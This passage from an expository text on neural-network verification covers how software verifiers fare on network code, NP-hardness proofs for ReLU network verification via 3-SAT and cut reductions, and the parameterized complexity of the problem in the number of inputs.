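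The C program differs from the network of the previous section in one respect, because the computer rounds the result of each operation to fit in a 32-bit `float`. In our example this never affects the output, because only x − 1 needs rounding, and only for x below ½, where the second ReLU outputs 0 anyway. But rounding can change how other functions behave. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). With real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller output, but with 32-bit numbers, increasing x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A software verifier can detect this and a verifier that reasons about real numbers cannot, which is the main reason to verify the code and not just the mathematical network.

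### Why dense arithmetic is hard for these tools

A typical program contains many tests and relatively little arithmetic, and each value depends on only a few others. Most software verifiers use this by slicing, which deletes code that cannot affect the assertion. In a fully connected network, each neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before it, so there is usually little to delete.

Arithmetic is also slow to check once a tool has translated it into bits. In one experiment, Biere and colleagues proved, one output bit at a time, that two designs of a 16-bit multiplier agree. Their fastest solver took less than a second for each of the three lowest bits, but 226 seconds for the second-highest. Computers are much faster now, and each multiplication in a network is simpler because the weights are constants, but a network combines thousands of multiplications and additions and rounds after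 each one. Because of the rounding, (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c), so a solver cannot freely rearrange a sum to simplify it.

This difficulty also arises without ReLUs. Manino and colleagues cite a finding that software verifiers could not prove two matrix-multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

Developers have also had less reason to work on such code. The 2004 version of CBMC replaced floating-point numbers with simpler fixed-point ones, though the tool now models every bit. Verifiers compete each year in SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the latest edition had 36,402 tasks in C, each with a program and a property to check. Many concern memory errors, integer overflow, concurrency or device drivers. The results of SV-COMP (2026) list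 1,400 tasks in the floating-point category, about 4% of the total. The best tool there scored 1,009 of 2,371 possible points, while the best in the loops category scored 982 of 1,319. These scores depend on which tasks the organisers chose, but the tools did better on loops, which are what make verification undecidable, than on floating-point arithmetic.

### Software verifiers on network code

Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test, a small one, in *NeuroCodeBench*. They collected 607 tasks in C, covering 32 networks and the mathematical functions that networks use, and gave six leading software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per task. All six returned many wrong verdicts relative to correct ones, and about half of the "unknown" verdicts were timeouts on the larger networks.

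The 2025 study expanded the collection to 912 tasks, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the expected answers in advance, from the way they had built the tasks, from exhaustive testing or from earlier competitions. They ran eight verifiers in their 2024 versions, again for 15 minutes per task:

| Verifier | Correctly "safe" | Correctly "unsafe" | Wrong | No verdict |
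|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% wrongly.

CBMC solved the most tasks, but nearly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, all of them false alarms in which it reported a violation in a safe program. Most involved functions such as the exponential, which CBMC allows to return almost any number. When the researchers supplied C code for these functions, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25, and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on ReLU networks that encode Boolean formulas, although ReLU doesn't need these functions. A user can detect a false alarm by running the network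 on the reported input and checking whether the output is allowed. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it called unsafe networks safe, and a "safe" verdict doesn't include an input to test.

A missing verdict doesn't always mean that a task was too hard. Almost a third of them came within seconds, often because a tool had met a function it did not support. For example, 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 tasks. ESBMC, another bounded model checker, gives a better idea of how far the method scales. It made no errors, and failed only when it ran out of time or memory. (The researchers help to develop ESBMC, but they ran the competition version unchanged.)

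ESBMC solved 72 of the 86 tasks about single layers, which had between 2 and 10 inputs. It did much worse on whole networks:

- **Networks with a guaranteed limit on how fast the output changes.** It solved 16 of 108 tasks, and ten of these involved the smallest networks, with layers four neurons wide. On wider networks it found some violations but proved nothing safe.
- **Networks that encode Boolean formulas.** It solved 16 of 96 tasks, none with more than eight variables. Eight variables have only 256 assignments, so a short program that tried them all would have settled the underlying formulas immediately.
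- **Networks that approximate a polynomial.** It solved 6 of 96 tasks, although these networks have a single input. The researchers had found the correct answers by running each network on every 32-bit number from −2 to 3, which is about two billion inputs. With two such inputs there would be more than 4 × 10¹⁸ pairs to try.

Another 331 tasks came from a competition for specialised network verifiers. These networks had two or three hidden layers, each with 32 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the tasks, and the other seven tools solved none. The specialised verifiers had already solved them all, treating all numbers as real. The researchers reproduced a violation in the C code for 206 of the 208 tasks known to have one, so rounding seldom changed the answer in those tasks. They had no comparable check for the safe tasks and relied on the specialised verifiers' results.

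The tools have improved, but not steadily. SV-COMP added the first version of the benchmark for its 2024 edition, and developers corrected many errors in response. On the 912 tasks, the 2023 version of ESBMC returned 295 wrong verdicts, and the 2024 version returned 162 correct verdicts and none wrong. The 2025 version returned 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version returned 114 correct and none wrong.

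## Why is the verification of a ReLU network NP-hard?

Trying every activation pattern takes exponential time, but a faster method might exist. To prove that verification is NP-hard, we translate every 3-SAT formula, in polynomial time, into a network and a query so that a violation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time verifier could then be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The proof has the same form as the reduction from halting to assertions, with a formula in place of the program P.

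Katz and colleagues published such a translation in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found and corrected a mistake in it in 2021, and the corrected version is short enough to give in full. Verification is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

### From clauses to neurons

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and give the network one input x_i for each Boolean variable X_i. Katz and colleagues assemble the rest from gadgets, which are small pieces of network that each do the work of one logical connective:

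- not(a) = 1 − a
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- and(c1, …, cm) = c1 + … + cm

The first gadget swaps 0 and 1. The second outputs 0 if a, b and c are all 0, because the ReLU then receives 1. If at least one is 1, the ReLU receives 0 or less, and the gadget outputs 1.

The third gadget adds the clause outputs to count the satisfied clauses, and the count reaches m when all m clauses are satisfied. The "or" gadget needs a ReLU to keep this count correct. If it only added a, b and c, a clause with two true literals would contribute 2 and could make up for a clause with none. The ReLU removes the surplus, so every satisfied clause contributes exactly 1.

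Sälzer and Lange illustrate the construction with the formula

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

Its network computes

y = or(x0, x1, x2) + or(1 − x0, x1, 1 − x2) + or(1 − x1, x2, x3).

On inputs of 0 and 1, y is the number of satisfied clauses. If the network could receive only such inputs, the reduction would be finished, with y = 3 as the forbidden output.

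### Inputs that are neither true nor false

But the inputs of a network are real numbers, so they can all be ½. Every literal, negated or not, then has the value ½. The three literals of each clause add up to 1½, so each "or" gadget outputs 1 and the network outputs m, whatever the formula is.

Eight different clauses can be written with X0, X1 and X2 if each variable appears once per clause, either plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so no assignment satisfies all eight. But the translated network outputs 8 when all inputs are ½, so a verifier would correctly report a violation even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

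A query made of linear inequalities that must all hold cannot exclude the value ½ while allowing 0 and 1, because a linear inequality satisfied by both 0 and 1 is also satisfied by every number between them. A query with alternatives could require "x0 = 0 or x0 = 1", a condition Bollig uses as an intermediate step. But such queries are NP-hard even for networks without ReLUs, because they can also directly require the three literals of each clause to add up to at least 1. To show that the hardness comes from the network, we need a simple query and a network that itself detects whether its inputs are 0 or 1.

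### The gadget that excluded nothing

For this purpose Katz and colleagues attached a further gadget to every input:

g(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small positive number. The allowed inputs were the numbers from 0 to 1, and the query required the output of g to lie between 0 and ε. They described it as "straightforward to show" that this happens exactly when x is within ε of 0 or of 1.

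This claim is false. If ε = 0.1 and x = 2ε = 0.2, the two ReLUs receive −0.1 and −0.7, so g outputs 0. That output is in the required range, although 0.2 is not within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange give this counterexample and add that for any ε up to ½, every x from 0 to 1 passes. As x increases from 0 to 1, g falls from ε to 0, stays there, and rises back to ε, so it never leaves the required range. In particular, x = ½ passes, and the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses still produces an unsafe network.

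Katz and colleagues also corrected the gadget themselves, in an extended version of their paper. It is enough to raise the lower limit and require g to output at least ε/2, because then x must be within ε/2 of 0 or 1. However, the inputs are then only approximately 0 or 1, and the errors add up. A false clause can contribute as much as 3ε/2, and a true one as little as 1 − ε/2. To tell m true clauses from m − 1 true ones and a false one, we need

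(m − 1) + 3ε/2 < m(1 − ε/2),

which means ε < 2/(m + 3). So ε has to shrink as the formula grows. This does no harm to the reduction, because such a fraction is short to write down.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska had offered another proof, but Sälzer and Lange found that it also failed where it converted real numbers to truth values. The proof used the sign of each number, treating all negative numbers as false. But numbers with the same sign can affect a sum differently. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but 2 − 3 is negative and 2 − 1 is positive.

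### A gadget that is zero only at 0 and 1

Sälzer and Lange's own repair does without ε. They replace g with

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

At most one of the two ReLUs is positive, and their sum is the distance between x and ½. So bool(x) = 0 exactly when this distance is ½, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. The two gadgets behave quite differently on the same inputs:

| x | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
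|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x), for ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| bool(x) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |

All six values of g lie between 0 and 0.1, but bool is 0 only in the first and last columns.

A linear formula cannot single out 0 and 1, because a linear function that is 0 at both is 0 everywhere between them. The ReLUs bend the line at ½, so each input has two acceptable values with a gap between them. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ acceptable combinations, one for each assignment.

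The network for the reduction now has n + 1 outputs: the count y, and z_i = bool(x_i) for each variable. The forbidden set contains the outputs with y = m and every z_i = 0, and all real inputs are allowed. If an assignment satisfies the formula, it gives y = m and every z_i = 0, so it is a violation. Conversely, in any violation each z_i is 0, so each input is 0 or 1, and since y = m, these inputs satisfy all the clauses. A violation therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so verification is NP-hard.

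Some gadgets, such as "not", output a weighted sum without applying ReLU, but every hidden neuron of a ReLU network applies ReLU. Two ReLU neurons can replace any neuron that outputs its weighted sum s unchanged, because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) for every number s.

### One hidden layer is enough

The network above has several layers and many outputs. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, even if the query only sets limits on individual inputs and on the output.

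They keep only the ReLU from each "or" gadget and insert the literals directly. For a clause with literals a, b and c, this gives the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a literal is x_i for X_i and 1 − x_i for "not X_i". On inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, so it acts as a penalty. They also drop the separate outputs z_i and add the ReLUs of the bool gadgets straight into y:

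y = sum over all variables of [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)] − sum over all clauses of ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

For n variables and m clauses, this takes 2n + m ReLUs, all in the same layer. The allowed inputs are those with every x_i between 0 and 1, and the forbidden output is y = n/2.

On allowed inputs, each square bracket is the distance from x_i to ½. It is at most ½, and it equals ½ only if x_i is 0 or 1. The first sum is therefore at most n/2. The penalties are never negative, so subtracting them cannot increase y, and y never exceeds n/2. Both directions of the proof follow:

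1. Suppose that some assignment satisfies the formula, and use its zeros and ones as the input. Every bracket equals ½. Every clause has a literal equal to 1, so its ReLU receives 0 or less and the penalty is 0. Hence y = n/2, and the input is a violation.
2. Suppose that an allowed input gives y = n/2. Then every bracket must equal ½, so every x_i is 0 or 1. Every penalty must be 0, so the literals of each clause add up to at least 1. Since each literal is 0 or 1, at least one of them is 1, and the input is a satisfying assignment.

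A single output can enforce all these conditions because n/2 is the largest value y can take. No term can exceed its maximum, so a gain in one term cannot offset a loss in another. The limits on the inputs are now necessary for the same reason. If x0 could be 2, its bracket would be 1½, and the extra 1 could offset the loss from a false clause.

### The example with eleven ReLUs

The formula above has four variables and three clauses, so its network has 2 · 4 + 3 = 11 ReLUs, and the forbidden output is 4/2 = 2. The three penalties simplify to

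- p1 = ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2)
- p2 = ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1)
- p3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)

The second, for example, comes from 1 − (1 − x0) − x1 − (1 − x2). Here is what the network computes for four inputs:

| Input (x0, x1, x2, x3) | Sum of the brackets | p1 | p2 | p3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
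| (0.9, 1, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

The first input is a satisfying assignment. The penalty neurons receive −2, 0 and 0, and y reaches 2. The second input makes the first clause false, which lowers y by 1. The third input is the one for which the simple construction failed. All the penalties are 0, as they were in that network, but the brackets are now 0 too, so y is far below the target.

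Each of the three clauses rules out two of the 16 assignments, and no assignment makes two clauses false. The other ten assignments satisfy the formula, so the network has exactly ten violations, all at corners of the four-dimensional box of allowed inputs. Testing random points in the box would practically never find one.

### Exact equality is not the cause

The proof leaves a wide margin, so the hardness does not come from demanding exactly y = 2, although the 1.9 in the last row of the table may suggest that it does. We can assume that each clause contains three different variables, because 3-SAT remains NP-hard with this restriction. Then rounding every x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1 turns any allowed input with y > n/2 − 1 into a satisfying assignment.

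Let d_i be the amount by which rounding changes x_i. The brackets then add up to n/2 minus the sum of all the d_i. Suppose that some clause is false after rounding. Its three literals are then 0, so before rounding they added up to D, the sum of the three corresponding d_i. The brackets add up to at most n/2 − D, and the penalty for this clause is at least 1 − D, so y is at most n/2 − 1, which contradicts the assumption.

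The maximum of y is therefore n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it is not. The problem is just as hard if we forbid all outputs of at least n/2 − ½ instead of only n/2, although the violations then fill regions around the corners. In the example, (0.9, 1, 1, 0) becomes a violation, and rounding it gives the satisfying assignment (1, 1, 1, 0).

We can use the same network to show that local robustness is NP-hard too. We treat the n inputs as the pixels of an image and y as the score for "cat", and add a second output, the score for "dog", that always equals n/2. For a grey image with every pixel at ½, y is 0, so the network classifies the image as a dog. We then let each pixel change by at most ½. The cat score can reach the dog score if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The same argument works if each pixel can change by at most a smaller amount ε. We replace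 x_i in the first layer with ½ + (x_i − ½)/(2ε), which stretches the range of allowed pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Translating a 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network takes polynomial time. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 600 ReLUs, twice as many as each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified has, and weights that are all −1, 0 or 1. So a verifier that settled every query about every ReLU network in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

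Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the whole class of cases and doesn't show that any single case is hard. It concerns how verification time grows as networks grow. For one network and one query, a program that prints the right answer runs in constant time, though someone must first find that answer. The theorem also doesn't show that verification is hard for a fixed network when only the query varies, because the number of activation patterns is then constant, though often enormous.

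The networks in this proof get wider as the number of Boolean variables grows. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical reductions use one neuron per Boolean variable, so they do not show whether verification is still NP-hard when the width is bounded by a constant.

The networks in the proof are also unusual because their weights come directly from a formula rather than from training. Sälzer and Lange write that practical applications easily meet the conditions for hardness, and they think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks that is fast to verify. This is a reasonable expectation for classes defined by the number of layers or the permitted weights, because such a class can include the networks from the reduction even if training would never produce them. It is less convincing for trained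 networks, because their weights come from data and the theorem doesn't establish whether they contain anything like a hard formula.

When Katz and colleagues announced the result, they expected their verifier to perform poorly in the worst case, but noted that its performance in practice could be "quite reasonable", as often happens with solvers for Boolean satisfiability. Their evidence came from a single family of 45 aircraft networks.

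## Are small, shallow or narrow networks easier to verify?

The networks in the hardness proof have many inputs and one wide hidden layer. Researchers have also studied networks with simpler weights, fewer connections, fewer neurons per layer or fewer inputs, and verification remains NP-complete under most of these restrictions. If we fix both the number of inputs and the number of layers, verification takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both numbers.

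### Simple weights and few connections

Sälzer and Lange prove that three values are enough for the weights and biases. Verification is NP-hard for networks in which every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, whatever positive rational numbers c and d we choose. Their proof again translates 3-SAT formulas, but it replaces the bool gadget with

disc(x) = d − c · ReLU(−cx) − c · ReLU(dx),

which is 0 only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². These two inputs now stand for true and false. If c = d = 1, the gadget computes 1 − |x|, and the two inputs are 1 and −1. Each Boolean variable also gets a second input for its negation, and one of the network's outputs is 0 only if the two inputs add up to 0.

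Some neurons in this proof output their weighted sum without applying ReLU. If c = d, we can replace each of them with two ReLUs as before, because the replacement only reverses the signs of some weights. So verification is still NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases have all been rounded to −1, 0 or 1.

Some queries are easy to answer if no weight is negative. Increasing an input then never decreases the output, so when each input has its own lower and upper limit, the output is largest with every input at its upper limit. Running the network once on those upper limits shows whether the output can exceed a given number.

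Removing most of the connections doesn't help either. Verification is still NP-hard if every neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. The "or" gadget of the previous section adds three literals in one neuron, but Sälzer and Lange split this work between three neurons in successive layers:

or(a, b, c) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − a − b) − c)).

If all three literals are 0, the innermost and middle ReLUs output 1 and the last outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the middle ReLU outputs 0 and the last outputs 1.

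### One hidden layer and a cut problem

One hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness, as we saw for inputs between 0 and 1. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves this without any limits on the inputs, for the very simple query of whether the output is ever positive. The proof starts from a problem about graphs whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether some cut has positive weight is NP-complete.

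The network has one input x_i for each vertex i and two ReLUs for each edge. It computes

f(x) = sum over all edges {i, j} of w_ij · [ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i)],

where w_ij is the weight of the edge. The square bracket equals |x_i − x_j|. If we give the vertices in one group the input 1 and those in the other group the input 0, the bracket is 1 for the edges between the groups and 0 for all others, so the output is the weight of the cut. A cut of positive weight is therefore a violation.

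For the other direction, suppose that some real inputs give a positive output. Take a triangle with vertices A, B and C, where the edge AB has weight 2 and the other two edges have weight −1. The inputs 4, 1 and 0 give

2 · 3 − 1 · 1 − 1 · 4 = 1.

We can also calculate this output from cuts. If we mark the three inputs on a number line, a point between 1 and 4 separates A from B and C, giving a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1. A point between 0 and 1 separates C from A and B, giving a cut of weight −2. Multiplying each weight by the length of its interval and adding the products gives 3 · 1 + 1 · (−2) = 1 again. The same calculation works for every graph and all inputs, so the output is always a sum of cut weights multiplied by non-negative lengths. If the output is positive, at least one of these cuts has positive weight.

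This network has no biases, so halving all the inputs halves the output. Scaling down the inputs can therefore bring any violation into an arbitrarily small ball around the origin, and suitable biases move that ball anywhere else. Froese and colleagues conclude that verification is hard for every set of allowed inputs that contains a ball. In the worst case, a local robustness query is no easier for a tiny ε than for a large one.

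The same network also shows that negative weights in the first layer are enough to make verification hard. If all the graph's edges have positive weights, the network's only negative weights are in the differences x_i − x_j. Deciding whether the output can reach a given number on inputs between 0 and 1 is then the maximum-cut problem, which is also NP-complete.

### Four neurons per layer

A network's width is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. A limit on width rules out the large networks that all the reductions so far construct.

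Verification takes polynomial time for networks of width 1. Each hidden layer in such a network turns one number z into ReLU(az + b), which either never decreases or never increases as z grows. The same is true of the whole network, so the inputs that give an output in a given range form a single interval. Bournez and colleagues show that a network of width 1 with one input and L hidden layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and an algorithm can compute them one layer at a time.

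At width 4, verification is NP-complete, even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1. The depth of these networks is roughly proportional to the number of variables times the number of clauses in the formula they encode. Bournez and colleagues compare such a network to a program, where the network's width corresponds to the number of variables the program keeps in memory. In this sense, verifying a loop-free program with four real variables is NP-hard.

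Their proof has to fit a whole assignment for a 3-SAT formula into one number. They write the number in base 4 and use the digit 1 for true and the digit 3 for false. For example, "Y1 is true and Y2 is false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network extracts the first digit with the function

- lead(x) = 1 for x up to ½,
- lead(x) = 8x − 3 for x from ½ to ¾,
- lead(x) = 3 for x from ¾.

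Numbers that begin with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that begin with 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so no valid number lies on the slope between ½ and ¾. Binary digits would leave no such gap. The first digit would change from 0 to 1 exactly at ½, and a ReLU network cannot jump there because it is continuous.

To remove the first digit, the network computes 4x − lead(x), which turns 0.13 into 0.3. It then puts the 1 back at the end, giving 0.31. Once it has done this for all n digits, they are back in their original order and the network can start on the next clause.

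A second number, p, records which clauses are false. At the start of a clause, the network replaces p with ¾ + p/4. The first true literal in the clause subtracts ¾, and later ones change nothing. Here are the steps for the assignment 0.13 and the formula

(Y1 or not Y2) and (not Y1 or Y2),

which has two literals per clause to keep the example short:

| Step | Digit | x afterwards (base 4) | p afterwards |
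|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.13 | 0 |
| Begin the clause "Y1 or not Y2" | | 0.13 | ¾ |
| Y1 is true, so the clause is true | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Y2 is false, so "not Y2" is true as well | 3 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Begin the clause "not Y1 or Y2" | | 0.13 | ¾ |
| Y1 is true, so "not Y1" is false | 1 | 0.31 | ¾ |
| Y2 is false | 3 | 0.13 | ¾ |

The final p is ¾ because the second clause is false. Each clause sets one base-4 digit of p, to 3 if the clause is false and to 0 if it is true. So the final p is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, as with 0.11, where both variables are true. Two neurons hold x and p, and a third handles intermediate results, so the proof would work at width 3 if the inputs were restricted to numbers that encode assignments in this way.

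### Rejecting the other inputs

The allowed inputs are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, and nearly all of them contain other digits. As with the input ½ in the previous section, such a number might produce the output 0 without representing an assignment. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a gadget that repeats one simple step n times:

- If the first digit of x is 1 or 3, remove it, so that x becomes 4x − 1 or 4x − 3.
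- If the first digit is 0 or 2, replace x with 1.

(For x = 1 itself, the formula 4x − 3 gives 1 again, so a number that has reached 1 stays there.) For n = 2, the step has these effects:

| x | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7/16 | ¾ | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Only 7/16 ends at 0. The number 0.45 begins with two valid digits, but more digits follow. In general, the result is 0 exactly for the 2ⁿ numbers that represent assignments. The network can single out so many points with few neurons because it repeats the same step for each digit.

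However, this step jumps from 1 to 0 at x = ¼ and at x = ¾, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep slope of width ε just below ¼ or ¾. Two neurons per layer can compute this continuous version, but it accepts some additional inputs. For example, when n = 2, the input ¼ − ε/4 is on a slope, so the first step maps it to ¼ and the second maps ¼ to 0.

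Every such input lies within ε of a number that has valid digits but may have too few of them, such as ¼, which is 0.1 in base 4. A further part of the network fills in the missing digits with 1s, so it treats ¼ as 0.11, and an input close to ¼ as a number close to 0.11. The output is then close to the output for a real assignment. The value of ε has to be extremely small, because later layers may greatly enlarge the remaining error. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the proof uses

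ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

For the formula with four variables and three clauses in the previous section, this is 4⁻⁴⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. A number this small can still be written compactly, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

The fourth neuron stores the gadget's result while the others evaluate the clauses. At the end, the network adds this result to the number of false clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, some input produces output 0; otherwise, every output is at least ½.

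A network of width 3 has no spare neuron to store the gadget's result. Bournez and colleagues tried putting the result into p at the start, but this fails for some inputs. They leave open whether verification is NP-hard at widths 2 and 3 for inputs from 0 to 1, and conjecture that it is already NP-hard at width 2.

The proof requires exact arithmetic because it encodes an assignment to 100 variables in 200 binary digits of a single input. It is therefore weaker evidence about networks used in practice than the proofs with weights −1, 0 and 1, but it still rules out a fast exact algorithm that works for all narrow networks, unless P = NP.

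### Counting regions when there are few inputs

A limit on the number of inputs does help if the network is also shallow. With one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight activation patterns never occurs on a region. With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of dimension d − 1, called hyperplanes. By a standard formula, n hyperplanes create at most

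1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

The formula comes from adding the hyperplanes one at a time and summing the number of regions each one adds. The first n − 1 hyperplanes divide the nth into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The nth hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so it has at most as many pieces as the number of regions that n − 1 hyperplanes can create in d − 1 dimensions.

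For 100 ReLUs and 5 inputs, the formula gives 79,375,496 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns. A computer that solved a thousand linear programs per second would need about 22 hours for the regions and 4 × 10¹⁹ years for the patterns. But the advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. With 100 or more inputs, the formula gives exactly 2¹⁰⁰, and even a small image has more than 100 pixels.

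*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that extends this idea to deeper networks. The algorithm keeps a list of regions, each with its inequalities and the linear formula that the network computes there. On each region, the weighted sums of the next layer are linear, so that layer's ReLUs again divide the region with hyperplanes. The algorithm lists the resulting pieces, discards those with zero volume, and moves on to the next layer. At the end, it solves a linear program for each region and each output condition.

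Every hidden layer can multiply the number of regions by roughly n^d, where n is now the width. Froese and colleagues count the output layer too, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ones, and the running time is

n^((ℓ − 1)d) · (a polynomial in the size of the query).

If the depth ℓ and the number of inputs d are fixed, the number of linear regions is bounded by a polynomial in the number of ReLUs, but its exponent soon becomes too large for the bound to be useful. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, the bound is about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. This is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns of 300 ReLUs, but still too many to list. If only the number of inputs is fixed and the depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with one input.

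### Can we remove the exponent?

For a network with n = 1,000 ReLUs and d = 10 inputs, n^d is 10³⁰, but 2^d · n² is only about 10⁹. Both are polynomial in n when d is fixed, but in the second expression the exponent of n is 2 whatever the value of d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where N is the length of the input, c is a constant and f may be any function of the parameter d.

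Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLUs, n, because enumeration solves at most 2ⁿ linear programs. A 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gave some reason to hope for a similar result in the number of input variables, d. They found a fixed-parameter algorithm for a related question that is coNP-complete in general: whether a single ReLU layer always gives different outputs for different inputs. Their algorithm takes time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial.

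The algorithm looks for a region where the active ReLUs do not determine the input, meaning that the input can move in some direction without changing their weighted sums. It chooses active ReLUs one at a time. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, limits each choice to at most d + 1 candidates, where d is the number of inputs. Each choice rules out another direction, so the algorithm needs at most d choices. With five inputs, it tries at most 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, regardless of how many ReLUs the layer has.

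For verification, the 2026 paper shows that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions. The complexity classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on each contain the one before. A problem is W[t]-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in W[t], and such problems are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that verifying networks with ℓ layers is W[ℓ − 1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard even for networks with one hidden layer (ℓ = 2).

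They also prove a more precise result from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and also unproved. If it is true, no algorithm verifies networks with d inputs and a fixed number of layers in time f(d) · N^o(d), so the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d.

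Listing the regions is therefore essentially optimal, but the result does not exclude a running time such as n^(d/2), which would reduce 10³⁰ steps to 10¹⁵. Froese and colleagues leave open whether such an improvement is possible. They do exclude an exponent proportional to ℓ + d, which would be much smaller than (ℓ − 1)d when ℓ and d are both large.

### From cliques to networks with few inputs

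The reductions from 3-SAT cannot prove these results because they require either one network input per Boolean variable or a depth that grows with the formula. Froese and colleagues instead reduce from the multicoloured clique problem. Given a graph whose vertices each have one of k colours, the problem is to decide whether we can choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. It is W[1]-hard for the parameter k, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^o(k) for graphs with n vertices.

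The network has only k inputs, one for each colour, however large the graph is. Each vertex gets a whole number as its label, and setting the input for red to 2 means choosing the red vertex with the label 2. The network consists of two kinds of gadget, all in one hidden layer:

1. **Vertices.** For each vertex with label w, three ReLUs produce a narrow spike in the input x for its colour: ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1). This is 1 at x = w, and falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛ on either side.
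2. **Edges.** For each edge, three more ReLUs produce a similar spike in the sum of two inputs. It is 1 when the sum equals the sum of the labels at the two ends of the edge, and falls to 0 at a distance of ¼.

The edge gadgets depend only on the sum of two inputs, so this sum has to identify the edge. If the red vertices had the labels 1 and 2 and the blue ones 3 and 4, the network could not distinguish the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3), because both sum to 5. Froese and colleagues therefore take the labels from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. With 1 and 2 for red and 4 and 8 for blue, the four sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10. If the only edge joins red 2 to blue 4, the inputs (2, 4) give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while (1, 4) give 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

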